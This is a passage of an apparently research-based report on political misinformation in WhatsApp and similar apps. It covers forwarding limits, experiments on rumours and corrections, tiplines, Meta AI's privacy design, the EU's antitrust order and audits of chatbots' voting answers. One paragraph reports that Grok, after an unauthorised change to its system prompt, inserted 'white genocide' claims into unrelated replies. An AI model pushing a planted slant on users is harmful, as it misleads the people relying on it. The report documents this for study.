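| Chance of forwarding | Chats per forward | People per chat | New recipients per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
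| 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 104 | 5.2 |

In groups of 104, a chain dies out only if fewer than one recipient in 104 forwards the message. The study left out groups of five or fewer, so the typical chat is smaller than 104. The model also treats every recipient as new, but real groups overlap, so a message increasingly reaches people who have already seen it.

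Simulations can account for overlap. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) mapped the public political groups they had joined in Brazil, India and Indonesia, linked groups that shared members, and simulated a message spreading through the network like an infection. The Indian network was the largest, with 5,839 groups and 362,739 users. They compared forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 chats. Lower limits made the spread about ten times slower, but a highly viral message still reached nearly everyone. In one run with a limit of five and delays taken from real data, 60% of the Indian users had seen the message after 200 minutes, while in Brazil it took about two days to reach half of them. Groups could have up to 256 members. At that size, the result in the simple model would stay far above 1 even with a limit of one chat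 per forward, unless almost nobody forwarded the message. Messages spread most easily in public groups, where strangers meet.

WhatsApp says that its 2019 limit cut forwarded messages by over 25% and its 2020 limit cut highly forwarded ones by over 70%. These figures look more encouraging than the simulations but do not contradict them, because WhatsApp counted messages of every kind, while the simulations tracked how far a single message could spread. Even if the 2019 limit cut the multiplier in the first example by the full 25%, it would fall only from 5 to 3.75, and the message would keep spreading. Mozilla points out that a fall in forwards does not show whether the limits disrupted any disinformation campaign, and that WhatsApp has not explained how it judges this.

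Mozilla asked WhatsApp to add a "pause and reflect" step before forwarding during elections. WhatsApp refused, arguing that the step would mostly affect harmless messages, that more than 60 countries were voting that year, and that a limit in one country would miss voters living abroad. In the model, a nudge that cuts the chance of forwarding by a fifth lowers a multiplier of 1 to 0.8, so the chain dies out, but it lowers a multiplier of 5 only to 4, which makes little difference.

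### How many of the messages are false

The Shorenstein Center, a Harvard research centre on media and politics, points out that researchers cannot measure exactly how common misinformation is without access to closed groups. Researchers have to rely on people's memories, public groups that anyone can join, or messages that users agree to donate.

Garimella and colleagues studied donated messages labeled "forwarded many times." Over 25% of these messages contained misinformation in the Indian sample, compared with 30% in Indonesia and 10% in Colombia. The Indian donors were 31 Hindu men from one village in Jharkhand, where mob violence was frequent. The village has many Muslims, but none took part, and much of the misinformation was mixed with hate speech against them. The Indonesian donors were students and the Colombians tended to be educated and left-leaning, so the three figures may differ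 more because of the donors than because of the countries.

The Uttar Pradesh study drew on a broader sample, with quotas for age, caste and religion in randomly chosen villages. A professional fact-checker reviewed the 2,019 viral items from the last three months of 2023 and classed 401 of them, about a fifth, as misinformation. The misinformation and other harmful messages, such as hate speech and propaganda, spread further than ordinary viral content. The researchers could see when a message reached each group but not where it came from, so they estimated the paths between groups.

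All these figures concern viral messages, which are a tiny part of what people receive. In *Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021), 89 of 909 viral messages contained misinformation, almost 10% of the viral messages but only 0.3% of all messages. About 1.5% of the messages in Uttar Pradesh were viral. If a fifth of those were false throughout the period, viral misinformation would also make up about 0.3% of all messages in the groups. These shares exclude false messages that never went viral, which nobody checked. Someone who gets 200 messages a day would see a viral falsehood every day or two, though hardly anyone receives the average mix of messages.

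The share of misinformation is higher in openly political groups. *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020) cites a study that found misinformation in over 13% of images from the 2019 Indian election. Gondwe's study cannot provide a comparable figure because he chose groups for their political activity. Of the messages he flagged as false or misleading, 41% appealed to fear, 32% appealed to identity, and 27% imitated journalism.

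### Whether exposure changes beliefs

In a 2024 survey across nine countries, cited by the Partnership for Information and Democracy, 52% of messaging app users said that political content from strangers had influenced their opinions significantly or somewhat. However, people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and the effects measured in experiments are smaller.

Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, ran an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. For three weeks, a random group turned off the automatic download of pictures, audio and video, the formats in which most rumours circulate, and agreed not to open any. A few days after the vote, all participants saw a list of true and false stories. The group without media remembered fewer of the false ones, by 0.38 standard deviations. If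 recall followed a bell curve, the average person in this group would have remembered fewer false stories than about 65% of the other group. They also remembered fewer true stories, but the drop was smaller.

The treatment barely changed participants' beliefs. On average, those who received it were no better than untreated participants at identifying false rumours, and no less polarised. But according to a summary by CSMaP, the New York University research centre that ran the experiment, people who had been getting political content several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely got any became worse. One explanation for the odd second result is that people who see few rumours also see few corrections, and the treatment removed those corrections too.

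*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Ventura 2025) reports similar results from a larger experiment with 2,220 people in India, South Africa and Brazil during the 2024 elections. Some limited WhatsApp to five minutes a day for four weeks, and others avoided its media. They saw fewer rumours, less news and less abuse, and they felt better, but they did not become better at judging what was true, and their political attitudes hardly changed. Four weeks may be too short for beliefs to shift. Many people may also have already doubted the rumours, or believed them for other reasons.

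Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, instead added WhatsApp content. Before the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, he recruited 3,056 people through Facebook advertisements and offered each a link to a group run by one of the two main parties, picked at random. He then randomly assigned the 1,491 who clicked to join the real group, a copy that showed only party officials' posts, or no group. Because he randomised only among people who had clicked, everyone he compared was willing to join.

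After about four weeks, members of the real groups were slightly better at telling true political news from false (0.17 standard deviations). Most of the gain came from greater confidence in true stories about the party whose group they had joined, and they learned little about its rival. Membership also moved them toward that party, mainly because of moderates, whose relative rating of the party and its leader rose by 0.20 standard deviations. People who disliked the party at the start did not turn further against it.

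Party posts on their own had no significant effect on knowledge or preferences. The real groups received 113 posts a day on average, only seven of them from officials, and their members were more likely to open what they received. So the other members made the difference, even though they were mostly strangers. Possible reasons include the greater volume, the chance to reply, and more trust in ordinary people than in parties, but Carney cannot separate them. His sample was 7% female and well educated, and participants had chosen to join, so the results may not hold for someone like Nomsa, who never asked to hear from a party.

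Carney's results are compatible with the Brazilian ones. Taking part in a lively group for a month can teach people things and persuade the undecided, even if removing rumours for three weeks does not make people wiser.

### Correcting a relative

Suppose Nomsa's daughter Lindiwe knows the Trump video is fake. She can point this out under the video, tell her brother privately, or say nothing. Most people seem to say nothing. In the groups that Garimella and colleagues studied, only a handful of members ever challenged a false claim.

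Manners partly explain why forwarded claims go uncorrected. Udupa and Wasserman note that in South Africa and Kenya, people see correcting a relative or a fellow church member as impolite or disrespectful to one's elders. British users have similar worries. *Misinformation rules!?* (2023), by Andrew Chadwick, Natalie-Anne Hall and Cristian Vaccari, draws on interviews with 33 people from a longer study of personal messaging. Participants feared that misinformation would damage their relationships, and some had set rules in advance about what members of their groups should not share. Agreeing on a rule beforehand means that members don't have to single out a relative later.

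Yet peer correction seems to work when somebody tries it. Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard tested it in an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India (*"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"*, 2023). Participants who saw another user dispute a false claim believed the claim substantially less, even when it touched on group identities. Citing a source in the correction seldom added much. The corrections came from invented users, though, so nobody in the experiment risked a quarrel with family by making one.

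In the South African party groups, members met fact-checks with sarcasm and mocking emojis, or dismissed them as propaganda or foreign interference. This may be partly because the members were committed partisans, while the Indian experiment drew on a wider public. They also already distrusted the organisations that issued the fact-checks, which probably mattered too. A fellow member is more likely to be listened to, but also has more to lose by speaking up.

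Telling Sipho privately would spare him embarrassment, but the video would stay uncorrected in the chat, and Nomsa might go on believing it.

### Tiplines

A tipline is an account to which users send suspicious messages for fact-checking. It doesn't weaken encryption, because recipients themselves choose to share the messages outside the chat. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) examines Checkpoint, a WhatsApp tipline that the media organisation PROTO ran during India's 2019 general election. Users sent it 88,662 text messages, of which 37,823 were distinct, and 48,978 images. The paper compares these with messages from more than 5,000 public political groups in the same period. The tipline received much of the most popular content, and most of that content reached it before appearing in the public groups.

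Tiplines work well for finding out what people are sharing, but less well for getting answers back to them. Fact-checkers have to sort through thousands of tips, many of which contain nothing they can check, and each reply goes to one person. Nomsa would have to doubt the video, know of a tipline, wait for the reply and then post it where her son would see it. WhatsApp says that fact-checking organisations in nearly 50 countries use its service, and some now use AI chatbots to answer part of the queries.

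*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites research suggesting that misinformation in India's WhatsApp networks could fall even if only a small group of users checked the claims they received. In the spread model, users who check claims lower the average chance of forwarding, and this helps most if they belong to many large groups, as the three people who spread the Trump video did.

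### Should anyone scan the messages?

Some people want platforms to look for harmful content despite encryption, usually through client-side scanning. Before the app encrypts a picture or video, software on the phone compares its fingerprint with those of known items. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file that stays nearly the same after cropping or compression. Liu and colleagues used such codes to recognise copies of the same item across groups, so the technique is feasible.

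The case for scanning messages is that false rumours can cause serious harm. In India, rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp and led to the killing of more than two dozen people. Forwarding limits slow such rumours but do not stop them, and tiplines reach only people who already have doubts. Scanning could block a known video in every chat at once.

Opponents answer that a phone that checks messages against a list no longer keeps them private, whatever happens to them afterwards. Whoever controls the list could expand it from kidnapping rumours to protest plans, and officials like those at the Cameroonian checkpoints would no longer need to stop buses to inspect phones. Activists also depend on these apps. Nigerians used WhatsApp to mobilise for the #EndSARS protests, and Zambian civil society groups have organised protests through it. The Partnership for Information and Democracy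 advises governments not to impose duties that make end-to-end encryption unworkable, and advises platforms to make mass forwarding harder instead.

For political claims, the opponents of checking messages against a list of claims judged false have the better argument. A kidnapping rumour is false whoever is in power, but somebody has to decide which claims about an election count as false, and a government that draws up the list is also competing in that election. A list also can't catch a new video until someone adds it, and by then the video may already have reached most of its audience. The Brazilian experiment suggests that the gain would be small, since a large drop in exposure to rumours left average beliefs unchanged. That last argument is weaker for rumours that lead to violence, because a few believers are enough to form a mob. Even for those rumours, measures that don't involve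 reading messages, such as smaller groups or a temporary block on repeat forwarding, should be tried first.

### Lessons for a new intermediary

An assistant that checks Nomsa's video would join a conversation that already has its own norms. It can show her a correct account, but the experiments in Brazil, India and South Africa give little reason to assume that this will change her beliefs. The number of false claims an assistant flags, or of people who read its answers, would therefore be a poor measure of its benefit. It would be better to measure whether users judge the next claim more accurately.

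The assistant also lacks Sipho's standing with his mother. If she already distrusts the news media, she may treat the assistant's answer the way the party groups treated fact-checks. Lindiwe could put the answer in her own words and send it herself. Based on the Indian experiment, she might not need to include the sources. She would still have to be willing to contradict her brother.

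## AI assistants inside messaging apps

Lindiwe may want to be sure that the Trump video is fake before she contradicts her brother. She can ask Meta AI, the assistant Meta has built into WhatsApp, without leaving the app. Users can ignore the assistant, but according to *What is Meta AI in WhatsApp*, a page from the Irish online safety site Webwise, they cannot hide it or switch it off.

### What leaves the encrypted chat

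Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a group chat, but any member can still forward a message, and asking Meta AI about a message usually sends it to Meta. WhatsApp says on its privacy page that Meta receives whatever people send to the assistant, whether in a one-on-one chat with it or in a group. The rest of the chat stays encrypted.

Lindiwe could forward the video to her own chat with Meta AI and add a note. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.18.8* reports that Meta may use what people share this way to improve its AI. WhatsApp has also tested an "Ask Meta AI" shortcut in the menu of each received message. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.23.24*, the shortcut opens a chat with the assistant and highlights the message there, but Meta receives nothing until the user types a question and presses send.

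She could also type "@Meta AI, is this real?" under the video, and the whole family would see her question and the reply. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that this exchange is not end-to-end encrypted and that Meta can use it to train its models.

Lindiwe makes this choice for Sipho too. He sent the video to his family, and she can share it with Meta without asking him. That hardly matters for a stranger's video, but she could do the same with a message in which Sipho says how he plans to vote.

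A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy limits this. It switches off some Meta AI features in a chat, blocks members from exporting the conversation and stops phones from saving its media automatically. It is off by default, and any member can change it unless the group's administrator has reserved that right. Members can still take screenshots of the chat and show them to any assistant.

In 2025 a viral post warned that Meta's AI could read every WhatsApp chat in which people had not turned on the Advanced Chat Privacy setting. EFF called this false, as did the Indian fact-checker Factly in *Meta AI cannot access WhatsApp groups, individual chats, or contact details* (2025). Meta sees only the messages that mention its assistant or that someone shares with it.

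### Private Processing

Some features, such as summaries of unread messages, have to read personal messages to work at all. For these Meta built a system called Private Processing. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets out how a request travels:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose.
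2. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
3. The phone checks the computer that will do the work. This is a "trusted execution environment", hardware that seals a running program off from everyone, including the computer's owner. The phone compares a fingerprint of the software on it with an outside log of approved versions and connects only if they match.
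4. The phone encrypts the request with a temporary key that only it and the sealed environment can use.
5. The model writes its answer inside that environment, which returns it encrypted and keeps no messages once the session ends.

Unlike with ordinary end-to-end encryption, one of Meta's computers reads the message, so privacy depends on nobody being able to look inside that computer. Meta lists ways this could fail, including dishonest employees, compromised suppliers and physical access to the machines, and acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly broken the guarantees of such hardware. The relay in step 2 is partly a defence against this, because it stops an attacker from steering a chosen person's messages to a machine the attacker controls. Two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, have audited the system. WABetaInfo reports that they found it met strong standards, while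 EFF mentions the problems they found and Meta's work to fix them.

In May 2026, Meta extended the system to whole conversations. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* describes Incognito Chat, whose messages Meta cannot read and which disappear by default. An official searching a phone at a checkpoint would therefore find little of these chats. A month later, WhatsApp began testing Side Chat, a panel next to a conversation where one member can privately ask Meta AI about what the others have written. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* says only a very small number of users had it.

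| How Lindiwe asks | Who in the family sees it | Can Meta read it? | What the assistant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "@Meta AI" in the family chat | everyone | yes | her question and anything shared with it |
| Forwarding to Meta AI | only Lindiwe | yes | the video and her note |
| Incognito Chat | only Lindiwe | no, according to Meta | typed text only, at launch |
| Side Chat (limited test) | only Lindiwe | no, according to Meta | the context of the family chat |

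This privacy makes the assistant harder to supervise. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when even its maker cannot see the questions. Outsiders can still send it test questions. But Meta could not do what Anthropic did for Claude and count how many chats concern an election, nor could it find the voters who had received a wrong polling date.

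### From the answer back to the group

Meta AI can search the internet, and in Side Chat search is on unless the user turns it off. For the Trump video, the assistant could look for news reports and published fact-checks. Search works well for claims that journalists have already examined, but the open web may contain nothing about a new rumour. An assistant that finds nothing should say so, but Nomsa could take "I found no reports of this" to mean either that the video is fake or that the media are hiding something.

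The app also limits what a user can ask. Incognito Chat did not accept images at launch (Quartz, 2026), so Lindiwe would have to type something like "Did Trump endorse MK?" A search can often settle that question, but the assistant cannot examine the video itself to judge whether it was fabricated.

Once Lindiwe has her answer, she still has to decide whether to share it, unless she asked through "@Meta AI". That route shows the answer to the family automatically, but they can already tell from her question that she doubts her brother.

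Agarwal, Shahid and Vashistha (2024), in *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups*, explored whether a bot could start a discussion about a harmful message. They showed 21 WhatsApp users in urban and rural India a mock-up of a group called "Best Friends Forever", in which someone forwards the message "All vaccinated people will die within 2 years". A bot in the group detects the message, asks members privately for their opinions and posts a summary without names. Participants liked the bot's neutrality and the chance to hear different views, but insisted on anonymity. They wanted to research a claim before giving an opinion but worried about the effort, so they suggested that AI help with the research too.

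Participants also doubted that the bot would achieve anything in a group where everyone already agrees. The South African party groups where members mocked fact-checks were groups of this kind. The participants were reacting to a mock-up, so it is unknown how a real group would treat such a bot. A bot that detects harmful messages on its own has to read every message, so its operator could see what encryption hides from everyone outside the chat. If members flag messages instead, someone still has to accuse a friend. A bot that responds only when members call on it, and posts the question without naming who asked, would avoid the worst of both problems.

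On the social network X, users tag Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post to ask whether it is true, and Grok replies publicly. Neowin's *WhatsApp beta adds new Meta AI fact check tool* likens the "Ask Meta AI" shortcut to this, but only the person who asked sees the shortcut's answer. On X, the post's author can object and other users can spot errors. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed quickly, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In private chats, each user would have seen only one strange answer. But Grok's public replies also reach many more people when they are wrong, and users are usually asking about a stranger's post, so embarrassment holds them back less than it would among family.

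### Who decides which assistants are present

Lindiwe can choose whether to ask an AI assistant in WhatsApp, but Meta has largely decided which ones are available to her there. Users could once message ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, like any other contact. Both connected through the WhatsApp Business API, the software link that companies use to send order notices and answer customers. In October 2025, Meta announced a ban on general-purpose chatbots using the API, effective January 2026. OpenAI and Perplexity withdrew their assistants, while Meta AI remained available.

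Competition authorities objected quickly. Italy's authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban while it investigated, and Brazil's, CADE, issued a similar order in January 2026. The European Commission (2026) opened an investigation in December 2025 and warned Meta in February that it might intervene before the case was over. Meta offered rivals access for a fee in March and offered them a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access.

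Meta calls the order "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free while ordinary European businesses pay. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that chatbots strained its systems, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

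Whether rival assistants need WhatsApp to reach people depends on the user. Someone with a fast connection can install ChatGPT in a minute and loses little if it disappears from WhatsApp, but someone who buys data in small bundles and uses only one or two apps may lose every assistant except Meta's. The argument for opening WhatsApp to rivals is therefore strongest in countries like Benin, where people have no rights under a European order. Citizens there have fewer other assistants to offset an error or slant in Meta AI.

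The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, Ferrari and Hirst (2026) reported in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*. Such orders are rare and do not always stay in force. In 2001, the court suspended one against the data company IMS Health within months, according to *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, a note by the law firm Steptoe.

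The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026) describes a WhatsApp trial in which users connect an outside AI agent to their account. The agent sees only its own chat with the user, which is not end-to-end encrypted because a Meta service carries the messages to the agent's developer. Users have to generate an access key and paste it into the platform that hosts the agent. Nomsa is unlikely to do this, so Meta would still choose her assistant.

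### What people ask an assistant on WhatsApp

Companies publish little about what people ask assistants in messaging apps, so researchers have built their own assistants. Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WaLLM*, put a general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp before the ban. They recruited users through personal contacts in Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the United States, and 96 of them produced 17,408 interactions. Eight enthusiasts wrote 83% of the questions that users typed themselves, so the figures mostly reflect a few people's use.

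The researchers classified a sample of 360 typed messages. Health and well-being was the most common topic, at 28%. The list of topics has no category for politics, but 12% of the messages asked the assistant to verify something, such as whether someone could put an mRNA vaccine in vegetables. People forward claims like this, and users asked the assistant about them even though nobody had presented it as a fact-checker.

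About 9% of the answers in the sample were unacceptable, meaning inaccurate or outdated without saying so clearly. Problem subjects included current news and local matters, and a rumour about the mayor's plans for the market would involve both. After nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable answers, users did not correct the assistant, rephrase the question or ask for another answer. Some may have noticed the error and moved on, and the sample contains only about 30 unacceptable answers. But most of the unchallenged errors came well into people's use of the service, so early experimenting explains few of them.

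The assistant also suggested follow-up questions, and 89% of those people chose were among the first two displayed. Meta's Side Chat suggests questions too. Whoever writes the suggestions therefore has some influence over what users ask next.

The charity GiveDirectly normally makes one-off cash payments of about $1,000 to rural households. Its *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* reports that it offered 832 recipients in extreme poverty in Rwanda a ChatGPT-based assistant on WhatsApp, with no restrictions on subject. Between November 2025 and April 2026 they sent 21,000 messages, or about 25 for each person offered access. The charity expected questions about the payments and about running a business. One person asked, "Who are you that you answer me?", and there were also questions about marriages, coughing children and market prices.

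Use rose late at night, when offices were closed and children asleep. Being available then may be the assistant's clearest advantage over a health worker or legal adviser who is hours away, and it would also help someone who wants to ask how to register to vote. But the assistant had three faults that most affect people like Ruth. It handled Kinyarwanda, the national language, unevenly. Voice messages, which people who read little need most, were slow and unreliable. It also had better information about the capital, Kigali, than about the villages where the recipients lived.

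GiveDirectly has measured how people used the assistant but not yet whether it helped them, and its examples include no political questions. Staff monitor messages for signs of danger, with the users' consent. This is sensible because someone may write about self-harm, but people might hesitate to criticise a local official in a chat that the charity paying them can read.

### Why a chat app may be the only route

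Benin has 16.4 million mobile connections, more than one per inhabitant, but only 32% of people have internet access. People in sub-Saharan Africa pay on average 2.4% of their monthly income for a gigabyte of data. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke et al., 2026) argues that an assistant could therefore make a large difference, because one question can replace several searches on a small screen, where comparing sources is difficult.

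A typical web page takes about two megabytes of data, while a 300-word answer from an AI assistant takes about two kilobytes of text, so a phone could receive hundreds of answers for the data that one page uses. WhatsApp also runs well on cheap phones, and many people already have it.

By the same arithmetic, if an answer comes with three links, opening them costs far more than the answer did, so Ruth will probably take the answer on trust. An assistant for users like her would do better to quote the decisive sentence of the council's minutes in the chat than to link to it. Two-thirds of people in Benin have no internet access, so an assistant on WhatsApp can reach them only through someone else.

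Eke and colleagues registered a trial with about 3,000 students at two public universities around Benin's presidential election of 12 April 2026. They planned to assign 1,000 students at random to each of three groups. One group would get nothing, another would be encouraged to use a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and the third would get the same chatbot plus AskVera, a fact-checking bot. The researchers would pay for the use of the tools and reward students for quizzes that encourage them to use the tools. They would then measure political knowledge, attitudes, turnout and choice of candidate.

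A fact-checking bot does a narrower job than a general assistant. A user sends it a claim and gets an assessment faster than from a human-run tipline, where users wait for a journalist. Comparing the two chatbot groups could show whether such a bot adds anything for people who already have a general assistant. The bot will not help with harmful messages that contain only insults or opinions, because they make no checkable claim.

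The trial's ability to detect an effect depends on how many students use the tools. A trial with two equal groups of n people has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, or 0.125 when n is 1,000. An effect of 0.17, which Carney found in Tamil Nadu, would be large enough to detect. But if the chatbot had that effect on the students who used it and only half did, the average difference between the groups would be 0.085, and the trial would probably miss it. Students in the first group may also use ChatGPT on their own, which would shrink the difference further.

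The intervention began on 2 April, so students had ten days with the chatbot before the vote. The trial can therefore provide better evidence about knowledge, which the team can still measure after the intervention ends in May, than about turnout. The trial is due to run until June 2027. University students read well and know how to look things up, so a positive result would show what an assistant can do for Clara on a tight budget, but Ruth might gain more or less.

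The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes an experiment planned for Brazil's national elections in October 2026, in which an AI will hold short WhatsApp conversations with people who distrust electoral institutions. The AI's methods will include motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that uses open questions to draw out a person's own reasons for changing. The aim is to have people reflect rather than to correct them. The experiment will test whether the conversations weaken conspiracy beliefs and increase trust in the democratic process. Evidence that they change beliefs would be important because seeing fewer rumours barely changed Brazilians' beliefs in 2022.

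More trust is a gain only if the institutions deserve it and people reach it by weighing evidence. A technique that raised trust whatever the evidence would work equally well for a government that had rigged the vote. The researchers could test for this by showing participants a false rumour about the count and a true report of an irregularity after the conversation. People who had learned to judge such claims would reject the rumour and take the report seriously, while those who had merely been reassured would dismiss both.

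## Answers to political questions: accuracy and what users learn

An assistant that reaches people through a chat app is useful to them only if they end up better informed. Judging this means asking whether its answers are correct, whether users learn from them, and whether they learn more than they would from a search engine or an official guide.

Whether an assistant answers correctly, whether users learn from the answer, and whether they would have learned as much elsewhere are separate questions. Suppose Clara asks how to vote by post. She may get the right deadline and forget it by the weekend. She may get the wrong deadline but see the correct one on her ballot papers. Or she may get the right one and remember it, although a leaflet on her doormat would have told her the same. An audit, in which outsiders put such questions to a system and score the answers, measures only accuracy.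 Measuring what users learn takes an experiment with people, and showing that they learned more than they would have elsewhere takes a comparison group that used another source.

### Audits of voting information

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts graded five AI models' answers to 26 questions a voter might ask. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, organised the test. All five models gave wrong answers about registering in Nevada, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). Four put the deadline weeks before the vote, although Nevadans can register on election day. Asked where to vote in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia, Google's Gemini replied that there was no voting precinct with that postcode. Meta called the test "meaningless"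 because the graders had used an API rather than the apps voters use.

Later audits tested newer assistants that can search the web. For *AI and Elections* (2026), States United, a US non-profit that works on elections, put voters' questions to ChatGPT and to the AI summaries above Google's search results, and checked each claim against official state websites. It did this in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, the second time with more questions in fewer states.

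For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six assistants 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. They chose the states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute. For each state, 15 of the questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask. The researchers wrote full answers to these in advance, including deadlines and exceptions, and analysts compared each reply with the prepared answer. The other five questions contained false or misleading claims.

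Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong. One source was an October test of seven chatbots by the consulting firm Dewey Square Group for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's figures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

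| Source of the figures | Date of test | Sample | Wrong or outdated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | January 2024 | 130 answers, five models | 51% | 38% |
| States United | September to October 2025 | 497 answers, six states | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) | no overall figure |
| States United | January to February 2026 | 402 answers, three states | 0% | 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor |
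| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 900 answers in English, ten states | 12% | 16% |
| NPR, via Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | seven chatbots | 13.9% | no figure |

Assistants have clearly improved since 2024. The reappearance of errors in the table does not show that they got worse again, because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. States United mostly asked broad ones, such as how to register or when the primary is, which official websites answer on their front pages. De la Fuente and colleagues asked about exceptions and recent changes. The States United results probably apply better to a voter in an ordinary situation, and the De la Fuente results to one who has moved house, lost her ID or made a mistake on her postal ballot.

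The finding of zero errors is also partly due to a change in Google's results. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the test, lists of links began to replace Google's summaries for election questions, and a list of links makes no claims that could be false. At most 323 of the 402 answers contained any text, and a sample of that size could easily show no errors even if the true error rate were as high as about 1%.

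Accuracy varied widely between assistants. In June, 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and between 61% and 66% for the other four. In the October test, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Since de la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once, and reached five of the six models through APIs, the exact ranking deserves less weight than the size of the gap. For instance, Claude's app shows a banner that directs people with election questions to TurboVote, a non-partisan service, but API tests don't include the banner.

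None of these audits included a human comparison, so they measured how often an assistant was wrong but not how often a voter using only the state's website would have been wrong.

### Typical faults

Outdated rules are the easiest errors to find when auditing voting information. A 2025 court ruling in Pennsylvania established that a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope cannot by itself disqualify a postal ballot, but all six assistants got this wrong in at least one of the two languages. Arizona gives voters five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature that officials cannot verify, but five of the six assistants said five business days, which was the rule under an older law. Old rules have usually been on the web for years and new ones for months, so both the training text and the search results contain more pages with the old rules.

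Another fault is applying the rules or races of the wrong place. Claude gave voters in a Michigan congressional district registration deadlines later than the real ones. In October 2026, the Washington Post had six chatbots write 3,000 voter guides. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a guide for a Missouri resident included a Senate seat that was not up for election. The rest of a voter guide depends on identifying the congressional district, but the chatbots failed to find it for an exact address 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong in 22% of cases, so only about four in ten answers gave the right one.

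Omissions are harder for a user to notice than false statements. ChatGPT named real candidates for governor but left some out in most of its answers, especially in Arizona, where at least nine people were running and others could still join. A user who sees only some of the names has no reason to suspect that others are missing. Omissions also depend on how a person asks, which favors users who already know what to ask. In Utah, postal ballots have a field for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. The signature check appeared in 10 of 12 answers when de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, but in only 4 of 36 when they asked a broader question about postal voting to which the rule was relevant.

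In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Most of the gap came from missing details rather than false ones, though the Spanish answers were no shorter. If the gap is this wide for a language with hundreds of millions of speakers, answers in Ruth's regional language are probably even worse.

AI assistants also sometimes cite sources that do not support their claims. States United mentions a study for The New York Times in which Google's AI summaries did this in 37% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The study used general questions, not election ones. A claim may still be true when its source does not support it, but the link gives users no good reason to trust it.

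These faults are worse when the assistant sounds certain, and de la Fuente and colleagues found that assistants often gave definite answers when the correct answer depended on circumstances. Sometimes the best answer is to refer the voter to election officials. When asked about polling places in 2024, GPT-4 listed none and sent the voter to the county, and graders preferred this to Gemini's long lists of wrong addresses. By 2026, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only about a third of its answers to other questions.

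Google went further by replacing its written summaries with lists of links, which removed the risk of error but also the guidance. The summaries had mentioned an official state site 56% of the time and cited about four sources each. The lists cited nearly ten without indicating which to open, which is little help to someone who buys mobile data in small bundles. When States United asked Google's AI why Google had made the change, the reply mentioned accuracy and making AI search more profitable. An assistant's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence, though the commercial incentive is real.

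### News questions

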